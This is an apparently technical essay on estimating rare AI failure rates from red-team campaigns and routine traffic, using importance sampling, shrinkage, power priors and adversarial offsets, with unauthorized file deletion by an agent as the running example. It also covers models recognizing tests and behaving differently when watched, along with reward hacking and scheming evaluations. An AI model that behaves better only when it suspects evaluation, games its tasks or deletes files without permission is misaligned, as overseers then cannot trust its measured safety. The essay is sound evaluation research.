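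The true rate is about 102 per million, but a single test of this size is unlikely to produce an estimate close to that. About 61% of the time, the test will find no ordinary failures and the estimate will be near 2.5 per million. About 30% of the time, it will find one and the estimate will be near 202. The 1,250 failures make the test look very informative, but the estimate depends almost entirely on whether one or two rare failures occur in the other half.

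Oversampling works best when it draws failures in proportion to how often they occur in deployment. If every input either always or never fails, the ideal Q(x) is proportional to D(x) × e(x). Every trial then fails and has the same weight, p(D), so the variance is zero. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the answer, but it includes a factor that red teams leave out, D(x). Testers have little reason to consider how likely a prompt is in deployment, so they may spend most of their effort on prompts that no user would send.

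A common safeguard is *defensive sampling*, which draws a fraction λ of the test inputs from the deployment distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 0.1.

### When a few inputs cause most failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance weights to measure error rates well below 1%. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability.) They filled the blanks in templates of grade-school math problems with different names and numbers, producing about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem.

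Most of the failures came from very few inputs. In one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. In a third, one value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors.

The method starts by sampling all values with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it uses importance weights to estimate the failure rate under uniform sampling. In the best case, Gemini on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow interval.

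That case is exceptional. In the same set of results, with the largest number of votes for each model, the next-largest saving was a factor of 17, and the median across 17 pairs of model and template was about 4.6. One pair had no saving, and its error rate was 2.6%, much higher than Gemini's on the other templates. The savings also depend on the voting, which filters out occasional errors and leaves consistent ones. For Gemini's best template, the saving was a factor of 1.06 with 4 votes, 2.75 with 8 and 156 with 16. Kim and colleagues also picked the most efficient sample sizes after seeing the results, so an evaluator who had to choose them in advance might save less.

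The concentration of failures is encouraging for file deletion, because a failure that depends on one odd circumstance is easier to measure once somebody has found that circumstance. But the weights for the math problems were exact because the problems came from a complete list on which every version was equally likely, and no such list exists for the ways people might ask an AI agent to tidy a folder.

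### Rare answers to a single prompt

Importance weights can also apply to a model's answers instead of its inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate e(x) for one fixed prompt when harmful answers to it are rare. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer y by P(y)/A(y), where P(y) is the original model's probability of giving that answer and A(y) is the altered model's. Language models compute the probability of every word they write, so anyone with access to the models' internals can get both probabilities.

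The researchers first showed that single answers can understate a model's risk and hide differences between models. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they gave only their single most likely answer. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

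Importance weighting produced estimates that matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison with direct sampling left out prompts that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were below 1 in a billion. The method also depends on the AI judge that labels the answers.

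Angell and colleagues' most important result for stratification came from having another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Conversations that seem to describe the same situation can therefore have very different failure rates, so applying the red team's 25% to all of them could be badly wrong. This is another reason to estimate a stratum's rate from randomly drawn conversations.

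Evaluators can also oversample rare answers without altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through writing many answers, copy the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. The copies split the original weight equally, so if the method turns an unfinished answer with a weight of 1/100 into four, each gets 1/400. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that failed.

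Poor guesses about which answers will end in failure make this estimate noisier but don't bias it. Liu and colleagues also note that evaluators who later change the definition of a failure can reuse the same answers, whereas a method that oversampled one type of failure may have too few examples of another.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

When failures have degrees of severity, an evaluator can approach the worst ones step by step. Eshra and colleagues do this with a method called RareTrap, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

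P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × ... × P(severe | last level).

They applied it to wasteful behavior, such as responses of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they started with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. The method then generated variations of the prompts behind those responses, keeping only variations that stayed above 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new set reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

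0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 in 10,000.

This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced only about one response that long, too few for a useful estimate. In four comparisons on more common events, the average RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim to have validated its estimates of much smaller probabilities.

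The starting prompts were random combinations of tokens, chosen with the help of a second language model. The choice of second model could greatly change the estimate. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with one set of starting prompts and 0.93% with another. These figures describe different input distributions, and the paper warns against reading either as an estimate of how often overlong responses occur in deployment. A more sophisticated sampling method makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't make the input distribution more realistic.

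File deletion would be harder to handle this way because a deletion either happens or doesn't. The evaluator would need some intermediate measure, such as how many steps the model took towards an unauthorized deletion.

Working in stages can also help when importance sampling finds nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that caused the rarest events, so it gave an estimate of zero. The paper's staged method, which works on the model's internal activity, avoided many of these zeros. It usually beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended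 to overestimate. An unbiased estimator can still be a bad choice for a safety decision if it usually gives an estimate of zero.

### Extrapolating from where failures are common

Importance weighting can only count failures that appear in the test sample. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare it with extrapolation, which makes a different assumption. They measure the failure rate in an altered model that fails often, estimate how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes as the alteration gets weaker, and follow that slope back to the original:

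estimated rate = measured rate × exp(−slope × distance).

If the altered model fails 12% of the time, the slope is 1.5 per step, and the original model is six steps away, the estimate is 12% × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of about 2.5, and the estimate could be much further off if the slope changes along the way.

The researchers tested ALE on insecure code written by versions of one open model, Qwen3-8B. They compared 41 estimates, each from a batch of 1,024 labeled samples, with direct counts from much larger samples. Of the 41, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The rarest failures occurred in only a few of every 100,000 samples, so measuring them directly could take hundreds of thousands of samples.

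The better method depended on *coverage*, the share of the original model's failures whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. The table gives five of the 12 results for longer pieces of code. A value of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

| Coverage | Extrapolation / direct count | Importance weighting / direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
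| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

With poor coverage, importance weighting could give an estimate almost 80 times too low because the altered model rarely wrote the kinds of bad code that mattered. The estimate could also be 11 times too high if one of those rare failures appeared by chance and got a huge weight. With good coverage, importance weighting was more accurate, and extrapolation once overestimated by a factor of five.

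Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate coverage only because they had the direct counts, which an evaluator who needs the method wouldn't have. A sensible precaution is to compute both estimates, as they do, and distrust the result when the two differ widely. ALE also gives no estimate if more than half of the altered model's samples fail, since the slope is then unlikely to stay constant.

A red team faces the same coverage problem. If its 12 campaigns found one way to cause deletions but users trigger them a different way, reweighting the campaigns cannot account for the failures they missed.

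### Human testers and adaptive attackers

All the weighting methods above depend on knowing how the test inputs or answers were generated. A human red team has no usable Q(x), because a tester can't say how likely she was to write a particular sentence or what she would have written on another day. The evaluator therefore can't calculate D(x)/Q(x).

In principle, one can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell red-team prompts from routine ones. A prompt equally typical of both would get a weight near 1. But 12 campaigns are far too few to train on, and attack prompts tend to look so different from ordinary ones that the classifier would separate them almost perfectly. The estimated weights would then be close to zero for most red-team prompts and very unstable for the few that resembled real use.

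Adaptation makes the correction harder, because a tester chooses each prompt after reading the model's last answer. Importance weighting can still correct for an automated search that changes its sampling distribution after every round, provided the search records the probability with which it chose each input. A human tester can't record these probabilities. But evaluators could have software choose the starting scenario at random from a list with stated probabilities and leave the rest of the campaign to the tester. They could then reweight the scenarios, though not the individual prompts.

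Real attackers also adapt, so D(x) may change over time. A published trick can go from nonexistent to common in a day, and attackers can abandon it after a fix. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks. Ordinary use changes too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates for a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions during deployment may explain part of this variation.

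For hostile traffic, then, a single deployment rate would look more precise than it is. It is better to report the success rate under attack separately and show how much it would add to the deployment rate under several assumed shares of hostile traffic, as in the table at the start of this section.

### The winner's curse

Selection also distorts the measured failure rates of the chosen prompts. Suppose testers try 200 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 5%. Each prompt has about a 1.15% chance of failing three or more times, so about two of the 200 will. If the testers report only those two, the reported failure rates will be 30% or more, at least six times the true rate.

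Results selected for being extreme are exaggerated on average, which is called the *winner's curse*. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies it in online experiments at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that seem to work best. The exaggeration is larger when measurements are noisier or the selection threshold is stricter, and smaller when the true effect is larger. Ten tries per prompt give a very noisy measurement, so red-team results can be badly exaggerated.

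The same thing can happen with whole categories. If testers ran 12 campaigns in each of 20 categories, and every category had a true success rate of 10%, about two categories would have three or more successes by luck. The 3 in 12 for file deletion is a fair estimate if the testers decided in advance to report that category, but it is probably too high if they picked it out of the 20 because it looked worst.

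The curse exaggerates only the rate and doesn't weaken the proof that the failure is possible.

### Shrinking the results or testing again

Shrinkage corrects the winner's curse by using results from the prompts that weren't selected. In the example with 200 identical prompts, the counts vary about as much as chance predicts. Empirical Bayes would therefore estimate little or no real difference between the prompts and pull the two apparent winners back to about 5%, their true rate.

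This correction requires the results for all 200 prompts, so it can't be applied to red-team reports that contain only the successful ones. A prior fitted to the two successful prompts alone would have a mean of at least 30%, and shrinking towards it would not correct for the selection.

Statisticians have long debated whether a Bayesian estimate based on complete records needs a further adjustment for selection. Mudd and colleagues explain that it doesn't if each case has its own true rate drawn from the prior and the evaluator then selects cases by their results. Choosing the worst of 200 different prompts fits this description if the prior is right. An adjustment is necessary if somebody tests the same prompt repeatedly and keeps only the batches with many failures, because those batches all measure one fixed rate.

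The prior can come from a fairly small collection. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution to the success rates of individual harmful requests and uses it to predict the risk from repeated attempts. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average prediction error only from 1.7 to 2.1. For the same total effort, predictions were worse when some requests got more tries than others. This is a concern for red teams, who naturally try promising prompts more often.

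The alternative is to rerun the selected prompts and estimate their rates from the new answers alone. Luck in the first round doesn't affect the second, so this removes the winner's curse without any prior. If each of the two selected prompts gets 50 new tries, one with a true rate of 5% should fail two or three times. Adding the first ten tries back in would restore some of the bias. With 3 failures in the first 10 tries and an expected 2.5 in the next 50, the combined estimate would be about 9%.

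Retesting is particularly useful when some of the selected prompts really do have high failure rates. Suppose 195 of the 200 prompts have a true failure rate of 5% and the other five have a rate of 50%. About seven prompts will fail at least three times in ten tries, two of them by luck. A beta prior that matches the mean and variance of the true rates has a strength of about 11 trials. It would lower a result of 5 in 10 to 27%, which is far too low for a prompt that fails half the time, and a result of 3 in 10 to 18%, which is far too high for a prompt with a true rate of 5%. Running each of the seven prompts 50 more times would separate the two groups almost perfectly and add 350 runs to the original 2,000.

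Mudd and colleagues prefer shrinkage to repeating experiments because repeating them on a large scale is prohibitively expensive at Meta. Rerunning a prompt usually costs very little, so for individual prompts, retesting should be preferred to shrinkage. Shrinkage is still useful for deciding which prompts to retest and for estimating the rates of the rest.

Searching for failures also tends to turn up prompts that fool the judge. A retest with the same judge won't reveal these errors, so testers should have a person or a different judge check the selected cases. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that agreement between judges can be misleading because nearly all the cases have the same label. If two judges each labeled a random 95% of the cases as failures, they would agree about 90% of the time without reading any answers.

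Repeating human campaigns is harder to justify, since each one may take an expert days. If file deletion stood out among 20 categories, 12 new campaigns would give an estimate free of the winner's curse, but with a wide margin of error. Shrinking the original result towards the other categories requires no new campaigns and gives the 21% from the previous section. An evaluator who can run only a few new campaigns could use the shrunken estimate as the prior and update it with the new results.

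## Using routine data at a discount

Reweighting requires the probability that testers would choose each input, and nobody knows that for a human red team. An evaluator may still believe that the 10,000 routine conversations contain some information about how often campaigns succeed, without knowing how much. Designers of clinical trials have the same problem when they want to use an older trial, with somewhat different patients, to support a small new one. They usually count the older data at a discount.

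### The power prior

In a *power prior*, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, the analyst raises the likelihood of the older data to a power a between 0 and 1. With the routine conversations in place of the older data, this gives

prior(q) ∝ L(q | routine data)ᵃ × starting prior(q),

where q is the campaign success rate and L is the likelihood. (This a is unrelated to the a in Beta(a, b).) At a = 0 the evaluator discards the routine data, and at a = 1 each conversation counts as much as a campaign.

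For counts, the power acts as a multiplier, so 1 failure in 10,000 conversations becomes a failures in 10,000a trials. With a starting prior of Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 3 successes in 12 campaigns, the estimate is

(0.5 + a + 3)/(1 + 10,000a + 12) = (3.5 + a)/(13 + 10,000a).

| Power a | Trials that the routine data count for | Estimated campaign success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 25.0% |
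| 0.001 | 10 | 15.2% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.36% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.045% |

The middle column shows the *prior effective sample size*, which *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) approximates as *a* times the number of older observations. It is much easier to judge than *a* itself. Even a power of 0.001 borrows ten trials with almost no failures from the routine data, enough to cut the estimate from 26.9% to 15.2%.

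A fixed power also gives routine data more total weight as they accumulate. If the evaluator kept a at 0.001 and scored a million conversations with 100 failures, the estimate would drop to 0.36%, even with no new campaign and the same routine failure rate. It is safer to limit the effective sample size and calculate a from that limit.

The power prior gives the routine data less weight, but the borrowed trials still pull the estimate towards 1 in 10,000. That is reasonable when either source might have the higher failure rate. Here the evaluator knows that skilled testers cause far more failures than ordinary users do, so borrowing biases the estimate downwards.

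### Letting the data choose the discount

Analysts who don't want to pick the weight *a* can use the *normalized power prior*, which gives *a* its own prior and lets the data update it. For file deletion, suppose the evaluator starts with a uniform prior on *a*, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After the 12 campaigns, about 96% of the probability is on values of *a* below 0.006, and the estimated success rate is about 17%. The conflict between the campaigns and the routine data pushes *a* toward 0, but 12 campaigns are too few to rule out small amounts of borrowing, which still affect the estimate.

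More campaigns would solve that problem. Shen (2023) proves in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, for a broad class of models, the distribution of the discounting parameter a converges to zero as data accumulate if the sources differ at all. With enough data, the method therefore stops borrowing even when the difference is trivial.

The normalized power prior also discounts historical data when the sources agree. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that the posterior distribution of a stays close to its prior. With normal measurements, identical observed means and a uniform prior, for example, unlimited new data can raise the average of a only from 0.5 to 0.6. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) instead chooses a to give the best predictions,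 which for fully compatible data means a = 1, or no discount. The discount therefore depends on the criterion used to choose a, even when the sources agree.

### Commensurate priors and the adversarial offset

A *commensurate prior* gives each source its own rate and models the distance between them. On the log-odds scale, with p as the routine failure rate,

logit(q) ~ Normal(logit(p), 1/τ).

The parameter τ measures how commensurate, or compatible, the sources are. A large τ forces the two rates together, and a τ near zero lets them differ. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* uses this form for yes-or-no outcomes in clinical trials.

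Chen and colleagues give τ a *spike-and-slab* prior, which mixes a narrow peak that favors heavy borrowing with a broad region that favors little. The peak is at 200, where the odds in the two sources would usually be within 15% of each other, and the broad region covers values from 0 to about 3. These are defaults for regression coefficients in medical trials, and Chen and colleagues warn analysts to scrutinize them for each problem.

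File deletion is far outside the range these defaults were designed for. With the routine rate held at 1 in 10,000, a τ of 1 gives an estimated campaign success rate of 0.3%, while a τ of 0.015 gives 24%. Estimating τ from the data within the broad region gives values around 0.05 and a success rate a little over 20%. The method preserves the red-team finding by giving the routine data almost no weight, so the evaluator gains very little from including them.

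The *adversarial offset* from the hierarchical model makes better use of what the evaluator knows. It centers the prior on the expected gap instead of on zero:

logit(q) ~ Normal(logit(p) + δ, ω²),

where δ is the average offset and ω is its spread. The earlier calculation showed how this lets campaigns change the routine estimate. It also works in the other direction. The estimates below again hold the routine rate at 1 in 10,000 and use the 3 successes in 12 campaigns.

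| Average offset δ | Spread ω | Estimated campaign success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 6 | 3 | 23% |
| 8.1 | 1 | 25% |

An offset of zero is a commensurate prior with a τ of 1. An offset of 6 still lowers the estimate, but for an understandable reason: campaigns against models with this routine record usually succeed about 4% of the time, so 3 in 12 was probably somewhat lucky. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on where the 6 came from.

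### Borrowing in clinical trials

Medical studies usually borrow from sources that are much more alike than conversations and campaigns. Chen and colleagues analyze a melanoma trial of interferon with 426 patients, borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug with 262. Both trials enrolled high-risk melanoma patients, compared the drug with observation and tracked relapses, though the earlier one had a stronger treatment effect and longer follow-up. In one of their analyses, they set the power a to 0.5, so the earlier patients count as about 131. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* applies power priors to the same two trials. Conversations and campaigns lack this similarity, so it can't justify a power of 0.5 for them.

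Before discounting, analysts can also discard older data that look irrelevant. In an HIV example, Chen and colleagues match patients on their initial characteristics and keep 103 of the older trial's 822 patients. An evaluator could similarly keep only the routine conversations in which the model had permission to delete some files but not others. But matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded, and no routine conversation involves a persistent tester.

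Another option is the *latent exchangeability prior*, which treats each older observation as either comparable to the new data or not and estimates the comparable share. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which its benefits vanished as the number of unrelated observations grew. Routine conversations seem likely to cause that problem, because nearly all of them are unrelated to deleting files.

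The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft from January, mentions Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022 and whose main trial formally borrowed from an earlier one. The draft also covers trials in children that borrow from adults. Without a discount, the adult results alone could satisfy the usual criteria for success, and the adult data would often outweigh the children's results. The bottom row of the power-prior table shows the same problem, with routine conversations in place of adults and campaigns in place of children.

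The FDA divides discounts into static ones, such as a fixed power, and dynamic ones, which borrow less when the sources disagree. Commensurate priors are dynamic, as are *mixture priors*, which combine an informative prior with a vague one. The agency also lets sponsors assume a bias parameter, the equivalent of an adversarial offset, when they have reliable evidence of the bias's size or reason to suspect a bias. Whichever method they use, sponsors should fix the prior in advance, justify the relevance of every source, report the effective sample size and simulate what happens when prior and data conflict.

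European rules are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear when regulators will accept Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials. The agency plans to publish draft advice in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028. It may ask for checks such as a "tipping point" analysis, which finds the prior at which the decision would change. If an evaluator's limit for campaign success were 5%, the power prior would cross it when a is about 0.0057. A developer who wanted to claim that the model met the limit would have to argue that about 175 routine conversations are worth one campaign, a claim that others could debate.

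Borrowing also involves a tradeoff, described in the title of the paper *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials are typically not possible when requiring strict type I error control*. A type I error is a false positive, which in a safety evaluation would mean clearing an unsafe model. An evaluator who strictly limits that error, however badly the sources conflict, usually can't also expect borrowing to make it easier to clear safe models.

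### Learning the offset from earlier releases

A developer that has both test results and deployment rates for earlier models can measure the offset between them. The best public data come from OpenAI's deployment simulation study, in which Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven were mostly disallowed content, such as hate speech, and the other nine covered misalignment, such as lying about tools, or awareness of being evaluated. An AI grader labeled the responses. The sample excluded business customers, programmers using the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

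The fit that they used to turn Challenging Prompts results into forecasts, available for nine of the content categories, was

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

with α and β estimated separately for each category from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If α were 1, the gap between the two log rates would be constant, much like a fixed adversarial offset. Other values of α allow the gap to change with the test result.

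The published rates are enough to calculate the log-odds offsets directly. Five of the nine categories appear below.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Self-harm | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Harassment | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Hate | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Sexual content | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The offset for violence barely moved over four releases, but the offset for hate fell by 2.3 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, a tenfold change in the odds. The offset for self-harm looked as stable as the one for violence until GPT-5.4, when an offset of 7 would have given a forecast about three times too low. Three earlier releases are too few to show how much an offset can vary.

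Extremism has no usable offset because none of the models failed on its challenging prompts. In the other eight categories, the offsets, averaged over the three earlier models, have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The prior with an average of 6 and a spread of 1 is therefore realistic for tests of this kind. Its average is probably too low for campaigns, because a challenging prompt gets one response while a tester can keep trying until something works. File deletion's raw offset of 8.1 is larger than any in the table, as expected if campaigns are a harder test.

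The log-log fit adds problems because it estimates two parameters from three points. For sexual content, models that failed the challenging prompts more often happened to have lower production rates, so the fitted α is about −1. GPT-5.4 did worse on the prompts than GPT-5.2, so the fit predicted a lower production rate of 53.9 per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 110.2. A prior that kept α near 1 unless there was strong evidence otherwise would have prevented this backwards prediction.

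### How well the simulation predicted deployment

The simulation avoids most of the offset and doesn't need to be fitted to earlier releases because its prompts come from real traffic. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a log scale across 60 combinations of category and model. OpenAI reports the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The earlier comparison of 92% with 54% for the direction of larger changes comes from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts got seven. Three of the prompts' six errors were for extremism, where they had produced no failures for any model and so gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. When small changes are included, the score is 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

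Williams and colleagues had preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4. They filed the first forecasts before its release in March, then improved the simulation and filed new ones in April before looking at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2, failed. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

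That score measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, so common behaviors dominate it. The simulation put the rate of fabricated facts at 127 per 100,000 when the real rate was 322, and this error alone lowered its score by more than the entire final deficit. Extremism affected the score about a seventieth as much. The failed test is therefore weak evidence about rare failures in either direction.

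The second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the fitted challenging-prompt forecasts, got some support (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses, and their audit found none.

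The simulation's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

File deletion also depends on tools, so unrealistic tool responses could distort its forecast. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator had none of these, the model was wrong only 11.6% of the time. Sessions that look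 real should have more realistic failure rates, but nobody has shown this for rare failures.

Outside evaluators can't see private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. An error of 2.44 times is small enough for a rough routine rate, and much smaller than the uncertainty in most offsets.

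### When the model recognizes a test

An offset should measure how much harder the testers' inputs are than ordinary ones, but it also includes any change in the model's behavior when the model recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such a change in GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
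| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about oversight ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming tests look for covert misbehavior, and reward-hacking tests check whether a model games its task. The first row shows only that the tests are recognizable. The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that answered a direct question, and it also classified every session of SWE-Bench, a standard coding test, as an evaluation. In those sessions, the model's own reasoning never mentioned an alignment evaluation.

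The second row depends heavily on which tests are included in the average. One large set about sabotaging safety evaluations had a rate of 43.7% and accounts for nearly all of the 26.8%, while several other scheming tests had a rate of zero. The third row is more worrying because of how much AI monitors judged the reasoning about oversight to have influenced the model's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use.

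None of this establishes that the model behaved better because it noticed a test, but the effect could be large. If d is the share of campaigns in which the model recognizes the test, then

measured rate = (1 − d) × rate when unaware + d × rate when aware.

Suppose the model recognized half of the file-deletion campaigns as tests and never deleted anything in those. A measured deletion rate of 25% would then mean a rate of 50% in the other half. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model treats an obviously artificial file system as a game in which deletions do no harm.

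Test awareness is especially troublesome for an offset learned from earlier releases. Suppose the offset has been 8.1, and a new model recognizes more tests, so campaigns succeed 10% of the time instead of 25%. Subtracting the old offset would cut the forecast for routine deletions to about a third, even though the model's behavior with real users hadn't changed. Evaluators should therefore measure awareness in every release and widen the offset's spread when awareness rises. Simulated deployments help with the routine side, because awareness in them was about as low as in real use, but they don't make a campaign harder to recognize as a test.

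### From common failures to rare, severe ones

The measured offsets come from failures that occurred between about 2 and 110 times per 100,000 responses. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. File deletion, at 1 in 10,000, is within range. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, an evaluator would need about 100 million to see ten cases and estimate the offset with even modest precision.

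Such failures probably have a different offset. The offset is the gap between two rates, so if testers succeed about equally often against common and rare failures, it must be larger for the rare ones. Suppose testers produce a severe failure in 25% of campaigns. With an offset of 6, its routine rate would be about 8 in 10,000, and a sample of 700,000 conversations, as large as the one for GPT-5.4, should contain nearly 600 cases. If the sample contained none, the rule of three would put the offset above 11, and the data would set no upper limit on it.

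The learned offset would greatly overstate the routine risk in that case. When testers find nothing, the estimate can instead be too low. GPT-5.4 had no recorded failures on the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, and the log-log fit predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses in production, but the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, where no model had any test failures, the fit predicted 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6. Tests will often find no severe failures either, and underestimating those does much more harm.

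Developers also train hardest against the worst outcomes, so the failures that remain may need unusual triggers, and a severe failure may require several steps that a single-response test never reaches. Both would change the offset between tests and ordinary use in ways that data on hate speech and harassment can't show. An evaluator could check whether the offset grows as failures get rarer across related behaviors, such as overwriting a temporary file, deleting a temporary file and deleting a user's documents. Without such evidence, the justified spread for a severe failure's offset is so wide that the two sources hardly affect each other's estimates.

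## How shrinkage hides rare failures

Shrinkage can make a dangerous category look ordinary even when all the data come from routine conversations. The simplest cause is that the standard methods treat the same share of every departure from the average as luck, however large the departure.

### The Clemente problem

The best-known example comes from baseball. Efron and Morris took the batting averages (the share of at-bats that end in a hit) of 18 players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and used shrinkage to predict their averages for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente had the best start, at .400. Shrinkage pulled his predicted average toward the group's .265, giving .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

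Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, credit Efron with naming this the "Clemente problem". Shrinkage greatly improved the predictions for the 18 players as a whole. Even predicting .265 for everyone would have been far better than using each player's own average. But shrinkage did not help Clemente, whose own average of .400 was too high by .054 and whose shrunken estimate of .290 was too low by .056.

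The method gives the group value the usual empirical Bayes weight, w = σ²/(σ² + A), where σ² is the variance due to luck and A is the variance of the players' true abilities. In the baseball data, w is about 0.79. Because w doesn't depend on the player's own result, the estimate moves about 79% of the way to the group value whether the player is slightly above average or far above it. Pericchi and Pérez trace this to two assumptions. The normal prior makes extreme abilities so improbable that luck always explains the same share of the gap, and the usual squared-error penalty makes the posterior mean the best estimate.

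Adding the squared errors over all groups lets the typical ones outvote the exceptional one. If J groups have true values θⱼ and every estimate moves towards c with the same weight w, the expected total squared error is

(1 − w)² × J × σ² + w² × Σ(θⱼ − c)².

The first term is the error from luck that remains after shrinkage, and the second is the error from moving groups away from their true values. The total is lowest at w = σ²/(σ² + A), where A is now the average of the squared distances (θⱼ − c)². One distant group adds only its squared distance divided by J to that average, so it has little effect on w when there are many groups.

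For a single group at distance d from c, the expected squared error is (1 − w)² × σ² + w² × d². This is worse than the σ² of the raw measurement whenever

d² > σ² + 2A.

In the baseball data, the break-even distance is about 1.24 standard errors. If the rest of the season reflects Clemente's true ability, he was about 1.22 away, which fits the near tie between his two errors.

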